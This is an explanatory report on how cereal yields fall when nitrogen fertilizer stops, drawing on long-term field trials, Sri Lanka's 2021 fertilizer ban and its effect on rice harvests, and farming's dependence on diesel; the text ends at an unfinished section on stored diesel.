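Y = 0.00877 N − 0.0000187 N²

Y is the yield as a fraction of the maximum at that site, which ranged from 2.8 to 12.8 tonnes per hectare. N is the total nitrogen available to the crop, from fertilizer and soil, in kilograms per hectare. The soil supply at each site was estimated by drawing a curve through the yields at different fertilizer rates and extending it left to zero yield. If the curve reaches zero yield at −46 kg, the soil is supplying the equivalent of 46 kg.

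The first term of the equation is the gain from nitrogen, and the second makes each additional kilogram add less yield than the one before. The curve peaks at about 234 kg. It accounts for 82% of the variation in relative yield, and when van Grinsven and colleagues predicted each trial from the other trials, the typical error was 0.5 tonnes per hectare.

A field that gets 180 kg of fertilizer nitrogen on a soil that supplies another 50 kg, close to the median of the 25 trials, would have 230 kg in all and a Y of 1.03. (Y slightly exceeds 1 because the curve is a fit.) Halving the fertilizer leaves 140 kg and a Y of 0.86, a loss of 16%. Stopping it leaves 50 kg and a Y of 0.39, a loss of 62%. Removing the second half of the fertilizer therefore reduces yield almost three times as much as removing the first half.

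The same calculation for fields that start with less fertilizer gives these long-term losses:

| Usual fertilizer nitrogen, kg/ha | Loss if the farmer applies 50 kg less | Loss if the rate is halved | Loss if fertilizer stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 | 5% | 16% | 62% |
| 120 | 18% | 22% | 59% |
| 60 | 38% | 21% | 47% |

Cutting fertilizer by 50 kg reduces the crop by 5% on a hectare that gets 180 kg and by 38% on one that gets 60 kg. The losses differ because each additional kilogram of fertilizer adds less grain than the one before. If the maximum yield is 9 tonnes, the first kilogram adds about 62 kg of grain and the 180th adds about 1.5 kg.

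If farmers halve the fertilizer on both fields, the lightly fertilized one loses only a little more yield than the heavily fertilized one, because halving a small rate removes few kilograms of nitrogen. If they stop fertilizing completely, the heavily fertilized field loses more, because its crop got most of its nitrogen from fertilizer.

The results depend on the soil. Using Broadbalk's 30 kg instead of 50 raises the losses for the field that gets 180 kg to 23% if fertilizer is halved and 76% if it stops. Broadbalk is an extreme case, though. Its plots without nitrogen yielded 19% of the maximum, compared with an average of 48% across the 25 trials. Winter barley at Speyer in Germany lost 74% without nitrogen. Wheat near Madrid lost only 30%, but its maximum was a low 3.55 tonnes, presumably because it was short of water.

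These are all long-term losses, and the first-year loss is smaller on land with a history of heavy fertilizer use. At 150 kg of nitrogen, a typical rate for cereals, the long-term curve for English wheat is nearly twice as steep as the first-year curve. Halving the nitrogen, which eventually lowers yields by 16%, might therefore lower the first harvest by about 8%. When nitrogen was withheld completely in 34 short-term maize trials in Nebraska, yields averaged 71% of the maximum, a loss of 29%. Yields in individual trials ranged from 45% to 99% of the maximum.

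Farmers who have never used much nitrogen get little or no such delay. In sub-Saharan Africa the soil is often already close to its long-term balance at a low nitrogen rate, so yields would fall nearly as much in the first year as in the long term. Van Grinsven and colleagues found no long-term trials there that met their criteria, so they checked the curve against short trials in Niger, where it fitted well, and in Malawi, where maize responded to nitrogen even more strongly.

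The choice of curve also changes global estimates. When van Grinsven and colleagues used their curve to redo an earlier estimate of global maize production, the estimate for the same amount of fertilizer fell by about 120 million tonnes, or 20%. They conclude that part of today's maize crop depends on soil nitrogen that farmers are not replacing.

### What happened when researchers stopped fertilizing

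A few experiments track how yields fall on the same land over time. The most detailed is at a University of Tokyo farm on volcanic soil, where researchers grew wheat in winter and maize in summer. Until 2007 the whole field got 252 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year, along with phosphorus and potassium. The researchers then stopped applying all three to half the field and tracked both halves for 11 years.

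*Exploring the Association Between Inherent Soil Nutrient Availability and Crop Responses* (Zhou, Ata-Ul-Karim and colleagues, 2022) reports that after fertilizer stopped, wheat dropped to about 30% of the fertilized crop over the first four years and then stayed at 10–25% from 2013 to 2018. Maize dropped about as fast for three years but then held at 31–46%. These figures come from the article's results section. Its abstract reports that wheat growth and nitrogen uptake fell "by" 29–69% from 2008 to 2011, but the results better support the wording in an earlier conference abstract, *Long-term Crop Response to Discontinuation of Fertilizer Input* (Ata-Ul-Karim, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which reports a fall "to" 29–69% of the fertilized crop.

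These percentages are for the whole plant above ground, and grain losses can be larger. In the third year, unfertilized maize plants weighed 47% less than fertilized ones, and the share of that weight in grain was 42% lower. Together, these reductions amount to a 69% loss of grain. The maize maintained its leaves and stalks but did not fill its ears properly. Wheat produced fewer ears but filled them normally, so its grain loss of 57–60% was about the same as its loss of total plant weight.

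The lack of nitrogen almost certainly caused the drop in yields, although the researchers had stopped phosphorus and potassium as well. Available phosphorus hardly changed in the first three years, while the nitrogen that soil microbes could readily release fell from 68 to 44 mg per kilogram of soil between 2008 and 2010. When the researchers put 140 kg of nitrogen per hectare back on some small patches, wheat yields there became nearly uniform, whereas yields in the rest of the unfertilized half varied widely from spot to spot.

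The Tokyo soil also shows how little the total nitrogen stock matters. Its density and nitrogen content imply about 5.7 tonnes of nitrogen per hectare in the top 20 cm in 2007, more than 20 years' worth of fertilizer. Only about 140 kg of this was readily available, and that fell to about 30 kg by 2017. The researchers could not randomize the treatments and instead divided one field in two, but a difference between the halves is unlikely to explain losses this large.

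Two Hungarian trials stopped the nitrogen alone. From 1965 to 1994 researchers grew wheat and maize at rates of up to 348 kg of nitrogen per hectare, then ended the old rates and measured how much the leftovers were worth. (Hungarian farmers had made dramatic cuts of their own in the preceding decade, according to *Effect and residual effect of N fertilisation on the N uptake*.) Bircsak, Csatho and colleagues (2005), in *Residual effects of previous nitrogen application in two Hungarian long-term field trials*, report these gains from the old nitrogen, in tonnes of grain per hectare:

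| | First year (wheat) | Second year (maize) | Third year (maize) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keszthely, sandy loam | 0.2–1.3 | 0.4–1.3 | 0.8–2.0 |
| Szentgyörgyvölgy, clay loam | 0.2–2.8 | 1.1–2.8 | 0.0–1.1 |

On the clay loam, the benefit of leftover nitrogen had shrunk by the third year, as expected. On the sandy loam it grew, which is odd if the leftover nitrogen was running down. The change of crop and the weather may explain the increase, but three seasons are too few to tell. The clay loam also had a layer of nitrate about 1.5 metres down, which ordinary topsoil tests would miss. At both sites, fresh nitrogen raised yields more than leftover nitrogen did, and the difference grew each year.

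Yields fell more smoothly on an American strip of maize. Bayer's *Long-Term Impact of Fertilizer Withdrawal on Corn Yield Potential and Soil Properties* reports yields without fertilizer of 11.6 tonnes per hectare in 2010, after a soybean crop, and 7.1 tonnes in 2011. The decline then slowed, and from about 2014 the yield levelled off near 4.4 tonnes. In 2023 it was 3.9 tonnes. This is one strip on one seed company's land, so weather and chance strongly affect the figures, but the 39% fall between the first and second harvests fits the release timetable above. The decline lasted longer in a Canadian trial, where unfertilized maize yields fell for eight years before settling at about 1 tonne per hectare.

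China has far more data. In the *Journal of Integrative Agriculture* in 2019, Wang, Wang and colleagues compared yields without fertilizer to yields with the usual amount, using 1,086 on-farm trials and 27 long-term experiments. For the major crops, the unfertilized yield averaged 54% of the fertilized yield over the first three years. It then fell further before settling at a level that depended on the kind of farming. The table lists these results with the others.

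| Crop and place | Share of fertilized yield at first | Share after many years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat, England | 55% (first year) | 19% |
| Maize, Nebraska | 71% (first year) | |
| Wheat, Tokyo (whole plant) | 29–69% (2008–2011) | 10–25% |
| Maize, Tokyo (whole plant) | 28–76% (2008–2011) | 31–46% |
| Major crops, China | 54% (first three years) | |
| Dry land with two crops a year, China | | about 20% |
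| Dry land with one crop a year, China | | 30–45% |
| Flooded rice, China | | 40–50% |

Two crops a year remove more nitrogen than one, which probably explains why double-cropped land ends up lowest. The speed of the decline varies as much as the final level. For the wheat–maize rotation in northern China, the curve that Wang and colleagues fitted starts at 52%, falls to about 42% after ten years, and levels off at 16% only after many decades. In Tokyo, with the same two crops, most of the decline took four years. One likely reason for the slower decline in northern China is air pollution, which deposited up to 31–55 kg of nitrogen per hectare on the fields each year.

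### Why flooded rice loses less

Most Asian rice grows in paddies, fields that are flooded for much of the season. *Effects of long-term fertilization on rice yield* describes a 27-year paddy trial in southern China. Plots given nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium averaged 75% more rice than unfertilized plots, which means the unfertilized plots yielded about 43% less. In one of the two southern rice systems that Wang and colleagues studied, unfertilized yields as a share of fertilized yields did not decline significantly over about three decades.

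Yields fall less in paddies partly because paddies supply more nitrogen themselves. Little oxygen reaches organic matter under water, so it decays slowly and more of it builds up. Paddies also have more nitrogen-fixing bacteria, and irrigation water brings in nutrients, including 11 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year in the area around Poyang Lake. The other reason is that fertilizer does less good in paddies. Urea spread on a paddy loses much of its nitrogen to the air as ammonia, and microbes in waterlogged soil turn nitrate back into nitrogen gas.

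Van Grinsven and colleagues fitted a separate curve to four trials in India and Nepal, where farmers grow rice in summer and wheat in winter:

Y = 0.00426 N − 0.0000044 N²

N here is the nitrogen for both crops together, so it is misleading to describe this response, as they do, as much weaker than that of the other cereals. If the general curve applied to each crop and each got half of the nitrogen, the combined curve would be Y = 0.00438 N − 0.0000047 N², which is almost identical to this one. The Chinese paddies are better evidence that rice yields fall less when fertilizer stops, and they suggest that a nitrogen shortage would start more mildly in a country living on rice than in one living on wheat or maize. Sri Lanka's rice harvest still fell sharply, however, after the country banned synthetic fertilizer in 2021.

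### Soils that hold up for decades

Researchers at Lethbridge, on the dry prairie of western Canada, have grown wheat on the same plots since 1911, and parts of those plots have never been fertilized. Yields on the unfertilized parts rose for about eight decades as weed control and varieties improved (Barker 2018, *Nitrogen balance in century-old wheat experiments*). They fell only in the last 20 years or so, partly because of weeds and unusual rainfall and partly because the soil was running short of nitrogen.

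The plots began on newly broken grassland, which is rich in organic matter. For the first half-century, the nitrogen that the wheat removed almost exactly matched what the top 15 cm of soil lost. Prairie farmers were in effect using up the soil's stored nitrogen. In Top Crop Manager's *Declining fertility after 98 years of wheat*, a researcher named Brandt says that soil fertility has "bottomed out" on other long-unfertilized Canadian plots.

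Few farms today have untouched grassland soil to draw on, but even some old farmland loses its fertility very slowly. At Tribune in Kansas, researchers have grown irrigated maize since 1961, and between 2001 and 2010 the plots given no nitrogen fertilizer still yielded 38% of the maximum, or about 4 tonnes per hectare. That much grain normally contains around 60 kg of nitrogen, but rain, dust and irrigation water bring those plots only about 18 kg a year. Van Grinsven and colleagues suspect either that the plots have another source of nitrogen or that the soil was still losing stored nitrogen after 40 years.

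The yield without fertilizer also depends on the previous crop. In a Wisconsin trial, the soil supplied maize with the equivalent of 49 kg of nitrogen when it followed maize, 140 kg when it followed soybeans, and 216 kg when it followed alfalfa, a legume grown for hay. On the general curve, 140 kg is enough for 86% of the maximum yield and 216 kg is enough for all of it. If fertilizer stopped, farmers could therefore still grow a normal maize crop, but only on land where they had just ploughed up alfalfa, and the nitrogen would not last for many more crops.

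### What the plots leave out

If a disaster took away fuel and pesticides along with nitrogen, yields would fall further than they do in these experiments, which often withhold only nitrogen. On Broadbalk, the strip without nitrogen still gets phosphorus, potassium, magnesium and, when needed, lime. A tractor ploughs it every autumn, and it gets herbicides, fungicides and insecticides. Before herbicides, the researchers had to leave parts of the field bare periodically to control weeds. Even with modern sprays, wheat grown year after year on the same land yields up to 1.3 tonnes per hectare less than wheat in rotation, because pests and diseases build up.

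These plots also receive nitrogen from the air, some of which comes from fertilizer used elsewhere. The air supplies about 20 of the 30 kg available to Broadbalk's unfertilized wheat, and farms and engines are major sources of it. At Lethbridge, harvests since 1967 have removed 20–30 kg more nitrogen per hectare each year than the fertilizer supplied, and the researchers suspect that some of it drifts in as ammonia from cattle feedlots upwind. If every farm ran out of fertilizer at once, less nitrogen would arrive from the air. Halving this amount on Broadbalk would cut its soil nitrogen supply to 20 kg, which would lower the unfertilized yield by about another third, based on the Broadbalk curve.

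Three years after fertilizer stopped in the small Tokyo field, grain yields within it varied by 42–52% around their average, although available soil nitrogen varied by only 9%. Across a country with many soils, some farmers would have a fair crop and others almost nothing. The evidence has a larger gap in the tropics, since Vonk and colleagues found no suitable experiments outside temperate climates.

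In other respects the plots overstate how far yields would fall on farms. Researchers on Broadbalk and in Tokyo remove the straw, and the nitrogen in it, after each harvest. The experiments also require them to keep sowing the same crops, however badly these do. Farmers could leave the straw, spread what manure they have on the fields most short of nitrogen, and switch some land to beans or clover. Clover seed and manure are scarce, so it is hard to say how much this would help in the first few years.

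## What did Sri Lanka's 2021 ban on fertilizer and pesticides show?

In April 2021 Sri Lanka's president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, announced that the country would stop importing chemical fertilizer and pesticides. The ban lasted a little over six months, and the main rice harvest that followed was 37% smaller than the one before. In the field trials, researchers withheld nitrogen from small plots, whereas farmers across Sri Lanka lost much of their supply at once and were free to replace it with manure, compost or anything else they could find.

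Rice is Sri Lanka's staple food, and farmers there grow two crops a year. They sow the main crop, Maha, around October and harvest it by March. It normally provides 60–65% of the year's paddy (unmilled rice). The smaller crop, Yala, grows from April to September.

### The ban and its reversal

The government had planned a slow change. In September 2020 the agriculture minister still spoke of raising the use of organic fertilizer by up to 30% within three years, according to *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025). The president announced the ban on 22 April 2021, the cabinet approved it on 27 April, and a legal notice put it into force on 6 May.

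Officials justified the ban on health grounds, mainly citing a chronic kidney disease of unknown cause in the north central region. Drechsel and colleagues found no study that justified a nationwide ban. The government was also running out of foreign currency while spending about $400 million a year on fertilizer imports and subsidies.

Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2023), in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*, estimate from customs records that four months into the ban, imports of the banned fertilizers had fallen by more than 99% relative to goods outside the ban. The agricultural economist Jeevika Weerahewa explains in Dullewe's *Impact of fertiliser ban* (2024) that farmers' use fell by less, because dealers still had fertilizer in stock and smugglers brought in more.

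The government looked for organic fertilizer abroad, with little success. It rejected a 99,000-tonne order of Chinese seaweed fertilizer because of microbes in it. Going by the prices that Drechsel and colleagues list, the seaweed fertilizer was about 10% nitrogen, so the whole order would have replaced only 15% of the nitrogen that rice normally got from urea. A liquid fertilizer from India contained about 4% nitrogen.

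After months of protests, the government lifted the ban on 24 November, when farmers had already sown most of the Maha crop. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Food Programme (WFP) sent a mission the following summer to assess the damage. According to the mission's report, *FAO/WFP Crop and Food Security Assessment Mission* (2022), a 50 kg bag of urea cost 40,000–50,000 rupees during the Maha season, compared with a subsidized 1,500 before the ban. Several farmers told the mission they could apply only 10–20% of the nitrogen their 2022 crops required.

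### Why compost could not replace urea

Drechsel and colleagues calculated whether Sri Lanka had enough organic nitrogen for its rice alone. Following the official recommendations on all the country's paddies takes about 89,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year. Their figures for the quantity and nitrogen content of each source give this supply:

| Source | Nitrogen, tonnes a year |
| --- | --- |
| Rice straw | 20,000–28,000 |
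| Manure from stall-fed cattle and buffalo | 7,000 |
| Compost from 175 municipal stations | 2,400 |
| Compost from 325 registered private producers | 700 |
| Total | 30,000–38,000 |

This is well under half of what the rice needs, and most of it was not new, since by official figures farmers already left up to 90% of the straw in their fields. Manure and compost could add about 10,000 tonnes, whereas urea had been supplying 65,500. Even those 10,000 tonnes would be available for rice only if vegetable growers, tea estates and coconut plantations took none of the manure and compost.

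A slower transition would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In a second scenario, towns collect 80–90% of their biodegradable waste by 2025, composters mix in nearly all the sludge from septic tanks, and farmers gather half the manure of animals that graze part of the time. The paper's cost figures imply that rice would still lack about 32,000 tonnes of nitrogen, or 36% of its needs.

Importing the missing nitrogen in organic form would have defeated the aim of saving foreign currency. A tonne of nitrogen cost $1,745 as urea, $5,020 as Chinese seaweed fertilizer and $63,131 as the Indian liquid fertilizer. Filling the first scenario's gap with seaweed fertilizer would have cost $272 million, more than twice the $114 million spent on urea for rice in a normal year.

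The share of rice farmers using organic fertilizer rose from 13% to 89%, but 95% of those who started making compost could not produce the recommended minimum of 5 tonnes per hectare. Replacing 100 kg of urea requires about 2.4 tonnes of good compost, which takes up about 50 times as much space. Most farmers who made compost put rice straw in it, which adds no nitrogen to the field if the straw would have been left there anyway. According to IWMI, the research institute where Drechsel works, some new suppliers sold mud from reservoir beds as compost.

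### How much rice did farmers lose?

The official figures are the best evidence. Each season the Department of Census and Statistics' *Paddy Statistics* draws on a crop-cutting survey, which takes sample harvests from about 4,000 tracts of paddy. The final figures for the 2021/22 Maha season, reported in the Daily Mirror's *National average rice yield hits nearly 50-year-low in Maha season*, show that output fell 37% to 1.93 million tonnes, even though the area was a record 766,000 hectares. The published fall in yield is 34%, but dividing output by harvested area gives a fall of 37%. The department may calculate yield using an area that excludes the banks between paddies.

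Farmers' accounts suggest a larger loss. The Hector Kobbekaduwa institute, a state research body, surveyed farmers in 11 districts and found a 53% drop in rice yield per acre, according to the Ministry of Agriculture's *Research reveals that paddy yield per acre declined by 53%*. CropLife Asia's *Impact Assessment Study of 2021 Ban on Conventional Pesticides and Fertilizers* puts the loss at 54%, based on interviews with 483 farmers, 148 of whom grew rice. CropLife Asia represents pesticide makers and paid for the survey.

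| Source | How it measured the loss | Change in yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official statistics | Sample harvests, compared with the previous Maha season | −34% to −37% |
| FAO and WFP | Official data and field visits, same comparison | about −40% |
| Ghose and colleagues | District statistics and satellite images, compared with the previous nine years | −32% |
| Hector Kobbekaduwa institute | Farmers' recollections, 11 districts | −53% |
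| CropLife Asia | Farmers' recollections, several crops | −54% |

Ghose and colleagues find a smaller drop partly because their nine-year baseline includes poor seasons, such as the drought of 2016/17. Their satellite estimates agree with the official statistics but don't independently confirm them, because the model that converts a field's greenness into a yield was trained on those same district statistics. The images are more useful for showing where the losses occurred.

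According to Dullewe, the institute attributes its higher figure to its smaller sample and the districts it left out. The choice of districts can't fully explain the difference, because Batticaloa, at 59%, is the only district that lost more than 53% in FAO and WFP's estimates, so no set of 11 districts could average that much. The institute's figure for the season before the ban, 1,818 kg per acre or about 4.5 tonnes per hectare, is close to the official 4.3. Its figure for the season after, 2.1 tonnes, is well below the official one. Farmers were recalling a harvest from nearly a year earlier, and the government had promised them compensation they had not received by mid-2022. Both could have led them to overstate the loss.

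The institute's survey also puts losses at 68% for maize, 57% for vegetables and 52% for potatoes, though these figures are probably too high for the same reason as its rice estimate. Drechsel and colleagues report that tea output fell by 18%, with estimated losses of $425 million. Ghose and colleagues found that exporters of the most fertilizer-dependent crops sold 33% less than other farm exporters about a year into the shortage.

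### Ban, currency crisis or pesticides?

Several other things went wrong at the same time. Sri Lanka's foreign reserves fell from an average of $8.6 billion in 2019 to $1.9 billion by May 2022, when the country defaulted on its debt. World fertilizer prices had soared, and floods hit some districts during planting.

The ban accounts for most of the fertilizer shortage in the Maha season. Importers of other goods were also short of dollars, but their imports did not collapse like imports of the banned fertilizer. World prices explain little of what farmers paid. At about $800 a tonne and 200 rupees to the dollar, 50 kg of urea cost about 8,000 rupees on the world market, a fifth or less of the local price. FAO and WFP reported that seed, machinery and fuel were adequate for the Maha crop. Many farmers whose fields flooded were able to replant, and dry weather later in the season caused moderate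 damage to late-sown fields.

In the Yala season of 2022 the ban was over, but a lack of foreign currency kept fertilizer scarce, and fuel was now scarce too. The mission saw yellowed fields, stunted plants and empty grains, and it forecast a crop of 1.12 million tonnes. Going by the official totals, farmers harvested about 1.46 million tonnes, 30% less than a year earlier. The difference from the forecast may be due to the 65,500 tonnes of urea that Sri Lanka bought with a loan from India. Spread over the 512,000 hectares that farmers eventually planted, that is about 59 kg of nitrogen per hectare.

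Nobody has separated the effects of losing fertilizer from those of losing pesticides. Drechsel and colleagues call the effect of the pesticide ban on yields a data gap. In the Hector Kobbekaduwa survey, the farmers who lost more than half their rice mostly blamed fertilizer, with 54% saying they had too little and 40% saying it came at the wrong time. But FAO and WFP describe weeds as widespread in both rice seasons, and weeds take up nitrogen that the rice needs. In the CropLife Asia survey, 81% of farmers reported more weeds, 77% more disease and 73% more insects. The pesticide ban also reduced the area planted with maize, because many farmers expected pests to ruin the crop.

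The size of the fall suggests that a lack of nitrogen was not the only cause. In the 27-year paddy trial in southern China, plots without any fertilizer yielded about 43% less than fertilized ones. Sri Lanka lost 37% in one season, although its farmers still applied a mixture of fertilizers on 61% of the paddy area, according to the Daily Mirror. Weeds, pests, bad weather and late fertilizer could account for some of the loss.

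### What an economic model missed

Ghose and colleagues also built a model of the Sri Lankan economy that predicts much smaller losses than farmers suffered. In the model, they raised the price of fertilizer from $0.31 to $0.58 per kg, the increase in the import data. Farmers in the model then use half as much fertilizer, and yields fall by between 1.3% for groundnuts and 14.3% for potatoes. The model's loss for rice is within that range, while the measured loss was over 30%.

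The gap comes largely from how the model turns fertilizer into crops. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, in which

yield ∝ (fertilizer)^α

when the other inputs stay the same. Halving the fertilizer multiplies the yield by 0.5^α, so a 14.3% loss corresponds to an α of about 0.22 and a 1.3% loss to about 0.02. Ghose and colleagues estimate α from what farmers spend on fertilizer relative to the value of the crop. An input that is cheap therefore gets a small α even if the crop depends on it heavily. The model also leaves out the missing pesticides, and its farmers can always buy fertilizer if they pay more. Many real farmers in late 2021 could not.

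The model suggests that the ban failed to save foreign currency, because it reduced farm exports by $137.7 million and fertilizer imports by only $11.5 million.

### Rice from abroad

Before the ban, Sri Lanka grew nearly all its own rice, importing only 16,000–25,000 tonnes a year from 2018 to 2020. It imported 472,000 tonnes in the first half of 2022 alone. Drechsel and colleagues put total imports at 800,000 tonnes of rice and animal feed, which cost more than the $400 million the country usually spent on fertilizer.

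With these imports, Sri Lanka had roughly enough rice to meet its needs. Milling turns 62.5–68% of the paddy's weight into rice, and the country needs a little over 2.5 million tonnes of rice a year, according to an article on Magzter. The 3.39 million tonnes of paddy from the two harvests of 2022 would have given 2.1–2.3 million tonnes of rice. Imports up to June brought that to at least 2.6 million tonnes, before subtracting seed, feed and waste.

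People went hungry mainly because they could not afford food. In July 2022 food prices were 91% higher than a year earlier, and many households had lost income. FAO and WFP classed 6.2 million people, 28% of the population, as moderately short of food and 66,000 as severely short. The poor harvest helped push up the price of rice, but the price of wheat flour more than tripled even though Sri Lanka grows no wheat.

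### A slow recovery

Total output took until 2025 to get back to nearly its old level. The figures below, in million tonnes of paddy, combine the official data in Dullewe, the Daily Mirror and FAO and WFP with the Central Bank of Sri Lanka's *Agriculture Data Bulletin* (2026):

| Year of harvest | Maha | Yala | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 3.06 | 2.09 | 5.15 |
| 2022 | 1.93 | 1.46 | 3.39 |
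| 2023 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 4.51 |
| 2024 | 2.72 | 1.98 | 4.70 |
| 2025 | 2.74 | 2.31 | 5.05 |

The recovery since 2023 came almost entirely from the Yala crop. The 2025 Maha harvest was still 10% smaller than in 2021. FAO gives an official estimate of 2.8 million tonnes for 2026, after a cyclone damaged young crops. UC Davis' *Implications for an Organic Future* reports that Maha yields were 17% below their pre-ban level in 2022/23 and about 14% below it in 2023/24. According to Fernando's *Sri Lanka's rice production poised for recovery*, the US Department of Agriculture expects 4.26 tonnes per hectare for 2026/27, which is about what farmers got before the ban.

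The delay was probably due to low fertilizer use rather than lasting damage to the soil. Weerahewa points out that the government did not restore the fertilizer subsidy when it lifted the ban and that world prices were high, so farmers continued to apply too little. Yields rose as fertilizer became affordable again. In 2026 disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz raised fertilizer prices again, and FAO suspects that some farmers used less.

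### From one island to a global halt

Sri Lanka's experience is good evidence that a country cannot improvise a replacement for synthetic nitrogen within a season. It had military help, hundreds of compost makers and farmers with a strong reason to try, but it still fell far short. Most countries would face the same obstacle, since their straw and much of their manure already go back to the fields.

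The 37% is a less reliable guide to what the world would lose. A global halt could reduce the first harvest by more, because Sri Lanka's shortage was partial and its tractors and combine harvesters had fuel. Its main crop was also flooded rice, which generally loses less than wheat or maize when fertilizer stops. The global loss could also be smaller, because some of the 37% came from missing pesticides and bad weather, and other governments might ration their remaining fertilizer better than Sri Lanka did. In either case, losses would grow after the first harvest as crops used up the nitrogen left in the soil by earlier fertilizer. Sri Lanka's farmers got urea again before that nitrogen could run down.

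Outside help mattered even more. Other countries sold Sri Lanka rice, India lent it money for urea, and the International Monetary Fund approved a $3 billion loan in 2023. If fertilizer production stopped everywhere, every importer would seek grain at once while exporters' harvests shrank.

The ban may also have reduced the area planted in the second season, a loss that field trials can't measure. Farmers planted a normal area for the Maha crop of 2021/22 because rice prices were high and the government had promised organic fertilizer and compensation. For the next crop, they had started work on only 248,000 hectares before the Indian urea arrived, and the area then roughly doubled, according to a report quoted by the Daily Mirror (2023). Part of that increase was probably planting progressing as normal. But the failed harvest had used up many farmers' savings, and FAO and WFP found that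 a large share of them had decided to sow less. In a longer halt, some fields might stay empty for the same reason, although hungry families would have a strong incentive to plant whatever they could.

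## How much of farming depends on diesel?

During the main rice season of Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban, farmers still had fuel for their tractors and combine harvesters. Without it, many could not have sown or harvested any crop. Almost every large machine on a mechanized farm has a diesel engine, but these machines use little fuel per hectare. Excluding irrigation, growing a hectare of American maize and delivering the grain takes about 50 litres of diesel, roughly one tank of a family car.

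### Diesel by the job

Michigan State University Extension's *Taming farm fuel costs using farm level planning* lists the diesel for each job on an example maize farm in 2026. In litres per hectare, it comes to this:

| Job | Diesel, litres per hectare |
| --- | --- |
| Breaking up and levelling the soil | 14.0 |
| Planting | 5.1 |
| Spreading fertilizer, twice | 2.8 |
| Spraying, twice | 1.5 |
| Carrying fertilizer and spray to the field | 1.6 |
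| Harvesting with a combine | 11.7 |
| Hauling the grain the first half mile | 1.7 |
| Hauling it ten miles more | 14.0 |
| Total | 52 |

Harvesting and hauling take just over half of the diesel. At a yield of 11 tonnes per hectare, the combine burns about one litre for every tonne of maize it harvests. Soybeans need only 38 litres per hectare, mainly because the example farm doesn't plough for them. Ploughing heavy clay takes 35–40% more fuel than ploughing loam, and ploughing sand takes 35–40% less.

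Farmers can save the most diesel by not ploughing. In CropWatch's *Fuel Requirements*, the work before harvest takes 49 litres per hectare with a mouldboard plough and 13 litres with no tillage. This saving depends on herbicide, because the no-till farmer in that comparison sprays twice, while the one who ploughs kills weeds by moving soil.

The Michigan list leaves out drying. Farmers often harvest maize too damp to keep, and most of them dry it with propane or natural gas. Drying maize from 20% to 15% moisture means evaporating about 700 kg of water for every 11 tonnes of dried grain. This takes at least 1.7 gigajoules of heat, equal to the energy in 46 litres of diesel, and real dryers use considerably more. A farmer without a dryer can leave the crop standing longer, but will lose some of it to wind, mould and birds.

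### A halt at planting and a halt at harvest

Farmers buy diesel even when it is expensive. Each extra dollar per gallon adds $5.61 to the cost of growing an acre of Michigan maize, or less than 4 cents a bushel at a modest yield of 150 bushels an acre. The average American price reached a record $6.05 a gallon on 11 September 2026, as the maize and soybean harvest began (Ingram and Thanawala, 2026, *Diesel prices are hitting record highs at a bad time*). Few farmers would leave a ripe crop unharvested because of that price.

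Running out of diesel limits how much land a farmer can sow and harvest, and how promptly. It has little effect on the individual maize plant, which grows without diesel once it is in the ground, apart from some late fertilizing and spraying.

A diesel shortage need not cut production in proportion, because a farmer can choose which jobs to drop. With half its usual diesel, the Michigan farm could crop only half its land if it did every job as before. If it skipped all tillage and stored the grain next to the field, it would need only about 24 litres per hectare and could crop nearly all its land. It would need a planter that can cut through last year's stalks, and moving the grain later would still take fuel.

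Delay works in a similar way. Suppose a farm needs 20 days to sow its land, and each day's delay in sowing a field cuts that field's yield by 1%. If the farm runs out of fuel halfway through and gets more 10 days later, the half sown late loses 10% of its yield, and the farm loses 5% overall. If the fuel arrives after the sowing season has closed, that half goes unsown and the farm loses 50%.

If diesel runs out at sowing time, farmers still have the seed and most of the fertilizer. The food shortfall comes months later, so people have some time to cut back on animal feed or look for other food. If it runs out at harvest, farmers have already used all the inputs, and the food is lost within weeks. But people can gather part of a standing crop by hand, while an unsown field yields nothing. The worst time for a fuel halt is probably the changeover between crops on land that grows two a year.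 In northern China, farmers harvest wheat and sow maize within a few weeks, so a halt then could damage both crops.

The shortages of 2026 are a weak test of how much farming depends on diesel, since most farmers could still buy fuel. *Global diesel shortage likely to last into 2027* (Khan and Cavale, 2026) reported in September that the wars in Iran and Ukraine had caused a global diesel shortage, which traders did not expect to ease before 2027. In June the head of IFAD, the UN's fund for farmers in poor countries, warned that fuel and fertilizer prices were leading farmers around the world to delay planting, as The Irish Times reported in *UN agency chief warns of coming food crisis due to Iran war* (2026).

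In Australia, much of the feared damage did not happen. In June the national forecasting bureau, ABARES, expected the winter crop to shrink by 21% to 54.5 million tonnes. Bernama, a news agency, reported that many growers would leave ploughed land unsown because of fuel and fertilizer prices and a dry outlook. The Australian Department of Agriculture (2026) reported that the dry outlook affected their decisions more than the costs did. UkrAgroConsult's *Australia expects a 21% decrease in winter crop yields* describes physical shortages as limited, apart from some at planting time. By September, after excellent growing conditions in parts of the south, the forecast had risen to 60.9 million tonnes. South Australian Treasury's *ABARES Crop Report Sep qtr 2026* (2026) found that the fuel and fertilizer problems had no significant effect on the crop's potential, because growers got what they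 needed, though at a higher price.

### From the wheat plains to the hand hoe

How much a country would lose without diesel depends on who or what does the work now. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, wanted to model farming after a worldwide loss of electricity, but found no world map of where farmers use machines. They used a map of tillage methods instead, because deep ploughing usually takes heavy machinery. They also counted land that farmers barely till as mechanized, since most of it lies in the Americas and Australia. (Their model links machinery to yield as well, most strongly for soybeans, at 36%.)

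In much of sub-Saharan Africa people till with hand hoes, and in the Ethiopian highlands oxen pull the plough. These farmers could still sow without diesel, but diesel trucks bring any fertilizer they use and carry grain to the towns.

Many farmers in India and China are harder to classify by their dependence on diesel. They have a hectare or two and own no large machines, but hire a tractor or combine for a day. Some long ago sold the bullocks that used to do the work. But their fields are small and many people live nearby, so they could return to hand labour much more easily than a grower in Nebraska or Western Australia.

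Dependence on diesel also varies by food. New Zealand dairy farms use about 55 litres of diesel per hectare, not much more than a wheat field, but a hectare of wheat feeds far more people. Per calorie, milk powder takes about seven times as much diesel as wheat.

### How long would stored diesel last?

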